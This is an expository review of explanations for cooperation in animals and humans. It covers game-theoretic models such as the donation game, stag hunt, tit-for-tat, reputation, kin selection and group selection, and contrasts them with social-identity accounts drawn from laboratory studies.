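# Why cooperation arises: game-theoretic and social-cognitive explanations in nature and among people

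## The two explanations and the ideas they rest on

Cooperation is behaviour that benefits others, and it often requires the individual to give something up. Biologists, economists and psychologists have long asked why it exists, since natural selection and self-interest both seem to work against such sacrifice. Their answers fall into two families. Strategic accounts explain cooperation by the benefits it brings to the cooperating individual or its genes, given what others do. Social-cognitive accounts explain it by psychological capacities for group life, such as thinking of oneself as part of a "we".

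Both kinds of explanation have to account for why strangers give each other money in the laboratory. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, placed British adults and Austrian students in anonymous groups of four and gave each person 100 units of experimental money. Each person decided, once, how much to keep and how much to put into a group account. Every unit in the account paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, including the giver, so a giver lost 0.6 on each unit while the group gained 0.6. Each member would finish with 100 if nobody gave and 160 if everyone gave everything, but a person who kept everything while the other three gave everything would finish with 220. Nobody could return a favour, build a reputation or punish someone for giving too little. People gave between 40 and 50 per cent of their money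 on average, although purely selfish players would have given nothing.

In other groups the researchers doubled the return to 0.8. This cut the giver's loss on each unit from 0.6 to 0.2 and raised the group's gain from 0.6 to 2.2, but giving did not change. That is hard to reconcile with either the view that givers weigh their own cost or the view that they weigh the group's gain. The result may be specific to this kind of game. Struwe and colleagues note that earlier experiments using one-off games with two players and two choices did find more cooperation when cooperation paid better.

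### Three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Its simplest model of costly help is the donation game. Two players each choose whether to pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*, without knowing the other's choice. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's payoff listed first.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
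|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

"Defecting" means not cooperating. It earns a player one unit more whatever the partner does: 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it does better than the alternative whatever others choose. When both players defect, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has only one Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 0, although both would have had 2 if they had cooperated.

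The donation game is one form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is named after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent. A two-player game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if a player does best by defecting against a cooperator, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating with a defector. A social dilemma extends the same problem to any number of people. Each does better by not cooperating, but all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The group account in the opening experiment is a four-player social dilemma of the kind economists call a public goods game.

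People can also fail to cooperate when nobody is tempted to cheat. In the stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Second player hunts stag | Second player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First player hunts stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First player hunts hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither choice is dominant. A hunter whose partner goes for the stag does best to go too, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which it never is in the donation game. Mutual hare hunting is also an equilibrium. The obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner. With these payoffs, the stag is the better bet only for a hunter who thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to join in. In *Selfishness examined*, Caporael, Dawes and colleagues (1989) call such situations "trust dilemmas" and distinguish them from social dilemmas, because private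 gain and group gain no longer conflict once there is trust.

The Hi-Lo game takes away the safe option as well. Two players each pick A or B and earn something only if they match.

| | Second player picks A | Second player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First player picks A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players should obviously pick B. But both picking A is also a Nash equilibrium, and the standard theory implies only that a player should pick whichever option they expect their partner to pick. Some theorists conclude that people solve such games by asking "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?", which is known as team reasoning.

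### From choice to inheritance

In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price adapted classical game theory, which is about players who reason, to creatures that need not reason. In evolutionary game theory, an individual inherits its strategy from its parents, and the payoffs are units of reproductive success. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common in the next generation.

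In the donation game, suppose that a fraction *x* of a population cooperates and that individuals meet at random, once. A cooperator receives 3 whenever it meets another cooperator and always gives up 1, so its average payoff is 3*x* − 1, while a defector's is 3*x*. Defectors do better by 1 at every value of *x*, so selection reduces the share of cooperators however common they were at first. This also lowers the population's average payoff, 2*x*, which is 2 when everyone cooperates and 0 when no one does.

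A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a population uses it, no rare mutant strategy can invade. A mutant strategy T cannot invade a population playing S if S earns more than T against S, or if they earn the same against S but S earns more than T against T. In the one-off donation game, defection is stable because a lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 while they earn 0. Cooperation is not, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2. In the stag hunt, both strategies are stable. Stag hunters earn 3*x* on average, where *x* is their share of the population, and hare hunters always earn 2. A population that starts with more than two thirds stag hunters therefore moves towards all stag hunters, and one that starts with less than two thirds moves towards all hare hunters.

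### The strategic account

Those results hold for individuals who meet at random and never again. Strategic theorists ask what happens when these conditions fail. Their strongest claim is that wherever help that requires sacrifice persists, enough of the benefit must return to the helper or to copies of the helper's genes. *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026) examined four ways this could happen: relatedness, reciprocity, partner choice and punishment. Relatives share the helper's genes, a partner may return the favour, generous individuals may attract better partners, and punishment leaves defectors worse off. Reputation is another, since bystanders may help those they have seen helping.

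The account applies equally to people and to animals with very simple minds. It does not imply that people are calculating or mean. A gene spreads if its effects leave more copies of it, and one such effect could be sincere affection for one's neighbours.

Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, set out several of strategic theorists' replies to an apparent counterexample, anonymous gifts between strangers. According to the "mismatch" hypothesis, human social emotions evolved in small groups where people nearly always met again, and they misfire in a laboratory much as a taste for sugar does in a supermarket. Another reply is that missing a lasting partnership can be a worse error than helping a stranger in vain. If the partnership's value is 20 times the loss from helping once, helping is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of starting one exceeds one in twenty,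 and a creature that follows this rule will help many strangers it never sees again. A third reply is that helping strangers is a way of finding out which of them would make good partners.

The mismatch hypothesis is the weakest of the three. Hunter-gatherers probably did meet strangers, in trade and in feuds, and people today give less when nobody is watching or when a relationship is about to end. People who notice these differences are not simply behaving as if they still lived in the ancestral environment. The argument from costly errors withstands this objection better, because it only requires people to be somewhat unsure whether an encounter is the last.

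### The social-cognitive account

Social-cognitive theorists begin with the group. Archaeologists have found no sign that human ancestors ever lived alone, and the primates from which humans descend were already social. Caporael and colleagues argue that early humans on the ground dealt with their environment through the group, which kept off predators and found food that came in scattered lumps too large for one person to eat. An individual who could not stay in a group of perhaps 15 to 30 people did not survive. Selection would then have favoured people who were good at belonging, which meant adopting the group's goals, favouring its members and keeping its trust. Such people cooperate without any prospect of a return from the particular act. Later societies could use flags, songs and uniforms to draw on the same capacities among millions of people who would never meet.

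The psychology behind this view owes most to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner devised to explain conflict between groups. Earlier researchers had traced such conflict to competition over scarce resources. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, accepted this explanation but thought it incomplete, because Tajfel's experiments had found discrimination even between "minimal groups", which had no conflict of interest, past hostility or contact. Participants sorted into these groups on trivial grounds still awarded more to anonymous members of their own group. Tajfel and Turner placed social behaviour on a scale from dealing with each other purely as individuals, as old friends do, to dealing with each other purely as members of groups, as soldiers of opposing armies do in battle. A person's social identity is the part of their self-conception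 that comes from belonging to a group, including the value and emotion they attach to membership. When this identity becomes prominent, people see themselves less as unique individuals and more as interchangeable members of the group, a shift that psychologists call depersonalization. This shift can lead to cooperation, because people who see the group as part of themselves no longer see giving to it as entirely a loss.

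This sort of favouritism also has a strategic explanation. In *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015) distinguish preferences, or how much people care what happens to fellow members, from beliefs about how those members will behave. Social identity theorists mostly appeal to preferences, while their rivals appeal to beliefs, arguing that people help their own group because they expect its members to help them in return.

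### Two kinds of "why"

Biologists separate proximate from ultimate explanations of behaviour. A proximate explanation describes how an individual's perceptions, feelings, hormones or reasoning produce the behaviour. An ultimate explanation describes why selection favoured the capacity for it. For example, people eat sugar because it tastes sweet, and it tastes sweet because ancestors who sought out ripe fruit left more descendants. Both explanations are true, and neither replaces the other. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen refined the distinction into four questions about any behaviour: what triggers it, what it is for, how it develops in an individual's lifetime, and how it arose in the history of the species.

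### How the dispute arose

The mathematics came first, and Hochberg, in *Complexity in the Evolution of Cooperation*, traces it to the game theory of John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and John Nash, and to the Prisoner's Dilemma of 1950. During the 1960s and 1970s, biologists explained how helping could evolve among relatives and between partners who trade favours. In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton joined the two lines of work by treating the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as an evolutionary contest. They showed that a strategy of returning like for like can withstand defectors if partners are likely enough to meet again.

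In 1989 Linnda Caporael, Robyn Dawes, John Orbell and Alphons van de Kragt attacked the whole approach. They used the term "egoistic incentive" theories for ideas as varied as Thomas Hobbes's case for a coercive state, Axelrod's reciprocity, the pangs of conscience, and the genetic interest in one's kin. All of these, they argued, explain cooperation in a social dilemma by adding a payoff that removes the dilemma. Researchers had shown many times that such payoffs work, but had hardly ever taken them away to see whether cooperation stopped. When Caporael and colleagues did so, in experiments where strangers made a single anonymous choice, a few minutes of discussion produced very high rates of giving. They argued that the "sociality hypothesis", which holds that life in small groups shaped human minds, explains cooperation better.

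Caporael and colleagues also conceded that automatic commitment to a group is not an evolutionarily stable strategy, because hypocrites who feign commitment and defect in secret would replace the sincere. They answered that successful hypocrisy is too hard, since it takes constant mental effort, a single slip can bring expulsion, and the easiest way to look like a cooperator is to be one. This answer is reasonable but also strategic, because it depends on how sincerity and hypocrisy affect the individual. Two of the commentators, the ecologist Thomas Caraco and the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, accepted much of their conclusion but objected that they had confused proximate with ultimate explanation. This objection raises the question of whether the game-theoretic and social-cognitive accounts compete at all.

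### What would tell them apart

Whatever the answer to that question, the two sides lead one to expect different things when an experimenter changes the situation, or the species.

| Situation | Strategic expectation | Social-cognitive expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repay, observe or punish the giver | Giving fades as people learn that it brings them nothing | Giving persists among people who see themselves as a group |
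| Payoffs stay the same, but people come to see themselves as one group | No change, unless they also come to expect more in return | Giving rises |
| The recipient does not know that the giver belongs to the same group | Favouritism disappears | Favouritism remains |
| Other species face similar costs and benefits | Cooperation appears wherever the returns are right, whatever the animal's mind is like | Cooperation that depends on a sense of "we" is rare or missing |

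The first row is the test that Caporael and colleagues had in mind. If people cooperate because of some incentive, they should cooperate less when it is removed. This is a fair test of the claim that people respond to the payoffs in front of them, but a much weaker test of the claim that evolution gave people habits that were beneficial on average, because a habit can outlast its reward. A defender of the strategic account can always attribute an unexplained gift to habit, or to the giver's private satisfaction. Caporael and colleagues object that inferring an incentive only from the choice it is supposed to explain makes the theory impossible to refute.

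Social-cognitive theorists can defend their own explanation in a similar way. If members of a close-knit group defect as soon as nobody can find out, a theorist can reply that they never really identified with the group. This reply is convincing only if the researcher measured or manipulated identification beforehand, just as the appeal to habit is convincing only if it predicts which gifts people will go on making.

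## Mathematical models of cooperation between individuals

Cooperators lose in the one-off donation game because they help whoever they meet, so defectors receive as much help as cooperators do. Cooperators can do better if more of the help reaches other cooperators. Models of kinship, repeated meetings and reputation describe three ways this can happen. In each model, cooperation depends on whether a number between 0 and 1 exceeds *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

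### Relatives

In 1964 William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours a gene that makes its bearer help relatives. Hamilton's rule is that the gene spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, *c* is the number the helper forgoes, and *r* is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a gene for helping full siblings spreads, since 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, but a gene for helping half-siblings does not, since 1/4 × 3 = 0.75.

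The rule follows from a small change to the earlier calculation for random meetings. Suppose a fraction *x* of the population cooperates and everyone plays the donation game with a full sibling. Half the time the sibling has inherited the same gene and behaves the same way. Otherwise the sibling cooperates with probability *x*, like a random member of the population. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability 1/2 + *x*/2, and a defector meets one with probability *x*/2. Cooperators earn 1.5*x* + 0.5 on average and defectors earn 1.5*x*. Cooperators therefore earn 0.5 more than defectors at every value of *x*, and this difference equals *rb* − *c*.

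### Partners who meet again

Kinship cannot explain help between strangers, whose relatedness is close to zero. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that unrelated individuals can benefit from exchanging favours if they stop helping partners who give nothing back, a mechanism called direct reciprocity.

Around 1980 Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other. The winner was the simplest of the 14 entries, tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. Tit-for-tat can never outscore the partner it is playing against, but it earned the most total points because its strategy led to long runs of mutual cooperation with many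 different programs.

Tit-for-tat's success depended on the competition. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, points out that a more forgiving program, tit-for-two-tats, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it, yet it lost the second. When Axelrod later let strategies evolve on a computer against a sample of the tournament entries, some of the evolved strategies that beat tit-for-tat began by defecting.

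A short calculation gives a more general result. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* that the same two players meet again, so that a partnership lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players earn *b* − *c* in every round. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns *b* in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat resists defectors if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

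With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the chance of another round, *w*, must exceed 1/3 for tit-for-tat to do better than constant defection. At exactly 1/3, the average partnership lasts 1.5 rounds, and two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as a defector earns in a single round. At *w* = 0.9, they each earn 20. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns more than steady cooperation only when *w* is below 1/3.

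Universal defection is still stable when the game is repeated, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in each first round and gains nothing. At *w* = 0.9, tit-for-tat does better than defection once more than one player in eighteen uses it. The repeated donation game therefore resembles a stag hunt, and a small cluster of reciprocators can be enough to start cooperation.

The rounds of a repeated game can all take place within a single meeting. Raihani and Bshary suggest that two people, even strangers who will never meet again, can divide an exchange into small instalments and stop as soon as the other side fails to deliver.

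### Mistakes

The calculation assumes that players never make mistakes. In the table below, two players cooperate until the first player defects by accident in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the first player's choice listed first.

| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Both play win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C |
| 2 (mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | C, D | D, D |
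| 4 | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C |

After one player defects by mistake, two tit-for-tat players retaliate in turn until another mistake, which may leave them both defecting. If both err equally often, they spend equal time in each of the four combinations of cooperation and defection over a long game. Their average payoff falls from 2 per round to 1, however rare the errors are.

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it forgives a fraction *g* of defections, a permanent defector earns 3*g* per round from it in a long game, while a cooperator earns 2. To keep defectors from earning more than cooperators, *g* must be no more than 2/3. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit, truncated to 0.66, as the optimal rate of forgiveness for these payoffs.

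Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last choice if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected. After the mistake in the table, the first player has earned 3 and keeps defecting, while the second has lost 1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation. Deliberate defection against this strategy is unprofitable, because it earns 3 and then 0 over two rounds, while cooperation would have earned 2 and 2. Win-stay lose-shift also keeps exploiting unconditional cooperators, which stops them from multiplying and giving defectors easy targets. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a permanent defector every second round.

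Cooperation also depends on whether players act simultaneously or take turns. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, observe that many favours in nature, such as grooming among primates, alternate between partners. Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift can both falter when players alternate, because their responses get out of sync. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated evolution among simple strategies that took turns and made errors. The populations settled into one of three states. In two, everyone used an uncooperative strategy. In the third, several cooperative strategies coexisted, and the most common was "Forgiver", which answers a defection with one defection and then offers to cooperate again.

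### Which strategies evolution reaches

No single strategy can resist displacement forever in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is repeated often enough. In 1987 the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the mathematician Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed how two other strategies can together displace tit-for-tat: tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting against each other, but tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the first defection, so it and suspicious tit-for-tat go on to cooperate. Tit-for-two-tats therefore spreads, and suspicious tit-for-tat then exploits its leniency and takes over.

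Simulated populations tend to cycle between cooperation and defection. Nowak (2026) found in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that the time spent in each state depends on population size and how often new strategies appear. With 100 individuals and one mutation per 10,000 updates, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With 1,000 individuals and one mutation per 100 updates, strategies based only on the previous round reached the maximum payoff in every version. In large populations, cooperation prevailed even when helping cost 99.7 per cent of the benefit it gave.

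Frequent mutation helps cooperation at two stages of the cycle between cooperation and defection. It supplies the reciprocators that invade a population of defectors. In a large population, it also maintains many kinds of reciprocator, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that usually allows defectors to return. At mutation rates above about 5 per cent, mutation overwhelms selection and the benefit disappears.

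These results greatly weaken the older view that reciprocity needs very favourable payoffs, but they rest on some generous assumptions. Most of the simulated partnerships never end, so *w* is in effect 1. New strategies also tend to have cooperation probabilities close to 0 or 1, and Nowak reports that the process works much less well if mutants are spread evenly over all the possibilities. A mutation rate of 1 per cent seems more plausible for habits that people copy and experiment with than for genes.

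### Reputation

Direct reciprocity requires the same two individuals to meet again, whereas in indirect reciprocity a third party returns the favour. In 1998 Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund modelled indirect reciprocity with "image scoring", in which a player's score rises whenever they help and falls whenever they refuse. Discriminating players help anyone except those they know to have a bad score.

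Let *q* be the probability of knowing the other person's score. Among discriminators who all have good scores, each person gains *b* by receiving help and loses *c* by giving it in each round. A defector gives no help but still receives it from those who do not know the defector's score, gaining *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Discriminators do better if *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), or *q* > *c*/*b*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, they must know the scores of more than a third of the people they meet.

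This calculation leaves out a flaw in image scoring. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector also lowers their own score, because the score records only the refusal. Discriminators would do better to help everyone, but then nobody would penalise defectors. To judge an action properly, observers must also know the recipient's reputation. Under a "standing" rule, refusing to help someone in bad standing is justified, so only refusing someone in good standing harms a person's reputation. The economic historian Avner Greif described such a rule among the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean. They agreed not to employ an agent who had cheated one of them, and they did not consider an agent who cheated that offender to be a cheat.

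The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable and found eight, now called the "leading eight". Under all eight, a person in good standing is justified in refusing to help a bad person. However, the rules assume that everyone agrees about who is good. If observers sometimes see different things, some may judge a refusal justified while others judge it an offence, and these disagreements spread.

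Gratitude alone cannot sustain cooperation if people ignore reputation. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, analysed people who, after receiving help, help someone new regardless of that person's record. In a population of such people and defectors, both groups receive the same amount of help on average, but only those who pass on help give anything up, so defectors take over. Dubey and Chakraborty found that people who pass on help can persist if others withhold help from known defectors.

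### An agent that infers motives

Tit-for-tat and the reputation rules respond to what others did, but people also consider why others did it. Psychologists call the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires a theory of mind. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built this ability into an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. The agent values its own payoff plus *B* times its partner's payoff, where *B* is its degree of belief that the partner has the same values. In the donation game, helping changes this total by −1 + 3*B*, so the agent helps if *B* exceeds 1/3, which is again *c*/*b*. It starts with *B* = 0.5, so it begins by helping.

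The agent then updates *B* using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If Alice keeps her money without provocation, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob has refused to help her, he recognises that she may be a reciprocator who doubts him. If she helps him anyway, he infers that she is an unconditional altruist. Enough evidence that she is one would lead Bob to stop helping her, because he cares only about those who share his conditional values.

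The researchers tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in games whose payoffs and number of options changed every time, where tit-for-tat cannot be defined. It competed with selfish and altruistic agents in a population of ten and became the most common type once pairs interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, it outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than 30 per cent of actions were mistakes. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the older strategies stopped sustaining cooperation when errors passed 10 per cent, while the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times that rate. It also sustained indirect reciprocity, since it can learn from watching others, but selfish agents won once observers misperceived 7.5 per cent of actions.

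This strategic model includes social cognition and gives good reason to think that understanding other minds can be worth the effort. The case is incomplete, because each agent already knows which types it might meet and the simulations leave out the mental effort involved. The agent also judges partners one by one and has no concept of a shared group. The model's success therefore supports the evolution of mind-reading and conditional concern for others, but does little to explain a sense of "we".

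### Too many equilibria and too many players

Even where reciprocity works, it is only one of many possible outcomes. By the folk theorem, players who are likely enough to meet again can sustain any pattern of play that gives both of them more than mutual defection. For example, if one player helps in every round and the other only in every second round, their average payoffs are 0.5 and 2.5. Both do better than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, so the threat that the other will stop cooperating can keep each player to this unfair arrangement. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. Zefferman agrees with Boyd that showing reciprocity is an equilibrium explains little when almost everything else is one too. A complete explanation must also show why a population reaches one equilibrium and not another, which Nowak's simulations address for pairs.

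Reciprocity faces a further difficulty in groups, which Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson analysed in 1988. Withdrawing help in a pair punishes only the defector, but in a public goods game it also punishes those who contributed. If reciprocators contribute only when everyone else does, a single defector ends cooperation for the whole group. When 90 per cent of a population are reciprocators, a random partner has a 90 per cent chance of being one, but the chance that all nine companions in a group of ten are reciprocators is only 39 per cent. In a group of fifty, it is about half of 1 per cent. Reciprocators who tolerate some defectors avoid this collapse, but those defectors then do better than the contributors.

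*Super-additive cooperation*, a study of repeated interaction combined with competition between groups, reports that repetition alone does not reliably support cooperation, even in pairs, when people can vary how much they give.

### Generosity in a single meeting

In all these models, the cooperators who benefit can expect something in return. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) sought to explain gifts between strangers in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. They modelled the argument that an individual can lose more by missing a lasting partnership than by giving help that is never returned. In each generation, 500 simulated individuals formed pairs. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly, and each individual received an imperfect cue about which kind of pair it was in. An individual could play tit-for-tat or defect throughout.

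In the first set of simulations, individuals drew the best possible conclusion from the cue, and selection acted on how they responded to that conclusion. At the start, those who believed a meeting was a one-off almost never cooperated, but after 10,000 generations they usually did. When half of all meetings were one-offs, and the helper lost 1 and the recipient gained 3, a belief that the meeting was a one-off was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Individuals with that belief still evolved to cooperate 87 per cent of the time if lasting relationships averaged five rounds, and 96 per cent if they averaged ten.

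With a partner who plays tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation bring a payoff of 20, while defecting brings 3. A 16 per cent chance of gaining the extra 17 gives an expected gain of about 2.7, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.84 from an 84 per cent chance of losing 1. When the researchers made the cue more reliable, so that the belief was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, cooperation in relationships averaging ten rounds fell to 47 per cent.

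In a second set of simulations, individuals always acted on their beliefs, and selection changed how much evidence they needed before believing that a meeting was a one-off. They evolved to need strong evidence. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of real one-offs and mistakenly defected in only 1 per cent of lasting relationships. Delton and colleagues conclude that generosity felt without any thought of gain could be a by-product of selection for reciprocity.

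The main objection is to the model's choice of strategies, which never let a defector make amends, so one selfish move destroys the relationship. The biologists Luke McNally and Colin Tanner suggested in 2011 that the benefit of opening generously would shrink if defectors could repent. Delton and colleagues, in *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), accepted that selection would be weaker but argued that it would still favour generosity.

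Zefferman then reran the model under all 750 combinations of conditions that its creators had used. With the original strategies, his results were similar to theirs. When he replaced permanent defectors with players who defected once and then cooperated, one-off cooperation became less common. In a third version, selfish players defected in the first round, cooperated in the second and then retaliated permanently against any defection, while some of the cooperative players used tit-for-two-tats. One-off cooperation almost disappeared, and individuals came to defect in the first round even when the cue strongly suggested a lasting relationship.

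In *An independent replication ...*, a commentary on Zefferman's paper, Delton and Krasnow (2014) replied that this agrees with their theory. In Zefferman's third version, opening with defection is best even in a relationship that is certain to last, so there is no harmful error to avoid. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked what uncertainty would add to it. The reply is sound, but it narrows the original claim. Their model shows that generosity extends to cases where repetition is uncertain if reciprocators open by cooperating. The folk theorem implies that repetition does not guarantee that they will.

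Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) later criticised the model in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. They argue that the evolved behaviour matches what an unbiased, rational individual would do, so it gives no reason to think that people have a built-in tendency to misjudge strangers. The calculation above supports them, since anyone who worked out the expected payoffs would help. They also found that generosity no longer evolves reliably if individuals can adjust their behaviour as they learn how long a relationship will last.

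The model also covers only pairs. Much of the unexplained giving in laboratories happens in larger groups, where reciprocity is least effective, so the model can explain it only if people carry habits from one-on-one dealings into groups.

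## Mathematical models in which groups matter

Reciprocity works badly in large groups, but competition between groups can also favour cooperation. If groups with many cooperators leave more offspring than groups with few, cooperation can spread even though defectors do better than cooperators inside every group. Biologists call this process group selection, or multilevel selection when they want to stress that individuals compete as well.

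### Losing in every group and gaining overall

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and the other with two. Without cooperation, everyone would have two offspring. Each cooperator has one fewer offspring as a result of cooperating, but gives every member of its group, including itself, an extra 0.5 offspring.

| | Mostly cooperators | Mostly defectors | Both groups |
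|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

The cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators produces 52 of the 80 offspring. In 1970 George Price, who later worked with Maynard Smith on evolutionary stability, published an equation that splits such a change into two parts. For groups of equal size, it is

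change in overall share = Cov(*W*, *p*)/*W̄* + E(*W* × Δ*p*)/*W̄*.

Here *p* is the share of cooperators in a group, *W* is the average number of offspring per member, Δ*p* is the change in *p* within the group, and *W̄* is the average of *W* across the groups. The first term, a covariance, measures how much groups with more cooperators out-reproduce the others. The second term is the average change in *p* within groups, weighted by how many offspring each group has. In the example, the first term is +0.09 and the second is −0.04, so the cooperators' share rises by 0.05.

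The first term shrinks as groups become more alike. If the 80 offspring form eight new groups of ten, four with five cooperators and four with six, the cooperators' share falls from 55 to 49 per cent a generation later. Migration has a similar effect. If the original groups exchanged a quarter of their members before anyone cooperated, they would contain 65 and 35 per cent cooperators, and the overall share would fall from 50 to 47 per cent. With these payoffs, cooperation spreads only if differences between groups make up more than a fifth of the population's variation. They make up 36 per cent at the start, but only 9 per cent after the exchange. If the groups never mixed, defectors would keep gaining inside each one, and the overall share of cooperators would eventually fall too.

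The cooperators in this example don't need to know that groups exist, and they could be bacteria. Group selection is therefore a game-theoretic explanation, based on payoffs and inheritance, rather than a social-cognitive one. It might explain why people evolved a sense of "we", but it can also favour cooperation among creatures without that sense.

### Altruism and war

War can offset migration if successful groups replace others often enough. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups with 26 members per generation, a quarter of whom moved to another group. Individuals inherited two traits. Altruists gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the group shared equally. "Parochial" individuals were hostile to outsiders, whereas tolerant ones gained 0.001 from each tolerant member of another group they met in peace. A hostile individual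 could therefore forgo up to 0.026, more than an altruist gave up.

Groups met in pairs, and the more parochial members they had, the more likely the meeting was to turn hostile. Only individuals who were both parochial and altruistic would fight. The chance that a hostile meeting led to war equalled the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups avoided war. If fighters made up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, the chance was 20 per cent. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side died. If the stronger side in this example won, half of the losing side's survivors died as well, and the winners' offspring took the empty places.

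The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, 4 per cent of individuals were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of individuals were parochial altruists, about three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate of war deaths in early human societies that is more than three times as high. A population could switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

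Neither altruism nor hostility could spread alone. Hostile individuals give up the benefits of peaceful contact, and without altruists to fight, they gain nothing in return. Altruistic groups replace others through wars, which don't occur without hostility. An individual with both traits, a parochial altruist, would still have more offspring by abandoning either one, even allowing for the greater risk of defeat. The combination spreads because groups with more fighters usually defeat groups with fewer, so the survivors who benefit from a victory are disproportionately fighters.

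The model is more ambitious than earlier ones that assumed frequent war, because it derives the amount of war from individuals' traits. But it shows only that such traits could have evolved together. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence for the genes they imagine. They also found fewer parochial altruists when groups were larger or migration was more common.

### Norms instead of genes

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich have built a theory of cultural group selection on the fact that migrants can adopt local customs but cannot change their genes. According to the theory, norms and institutions spread because groups that have them outcompete other groups, or because other groups copy them.

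The theory first has to explain why groups stay different. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review, lists several reasons. People tend to copy the majority or prestigious people, and they punish anyone who breaks shared rules. If the migrants in the two-group example adopted their new neighbours' habits, the groups would stay as different as before. Richerson notes in *Human Cooperation is a Complex Problem with Many Possible Solutions* (2013) that language barriers also slow the spread of institutions.

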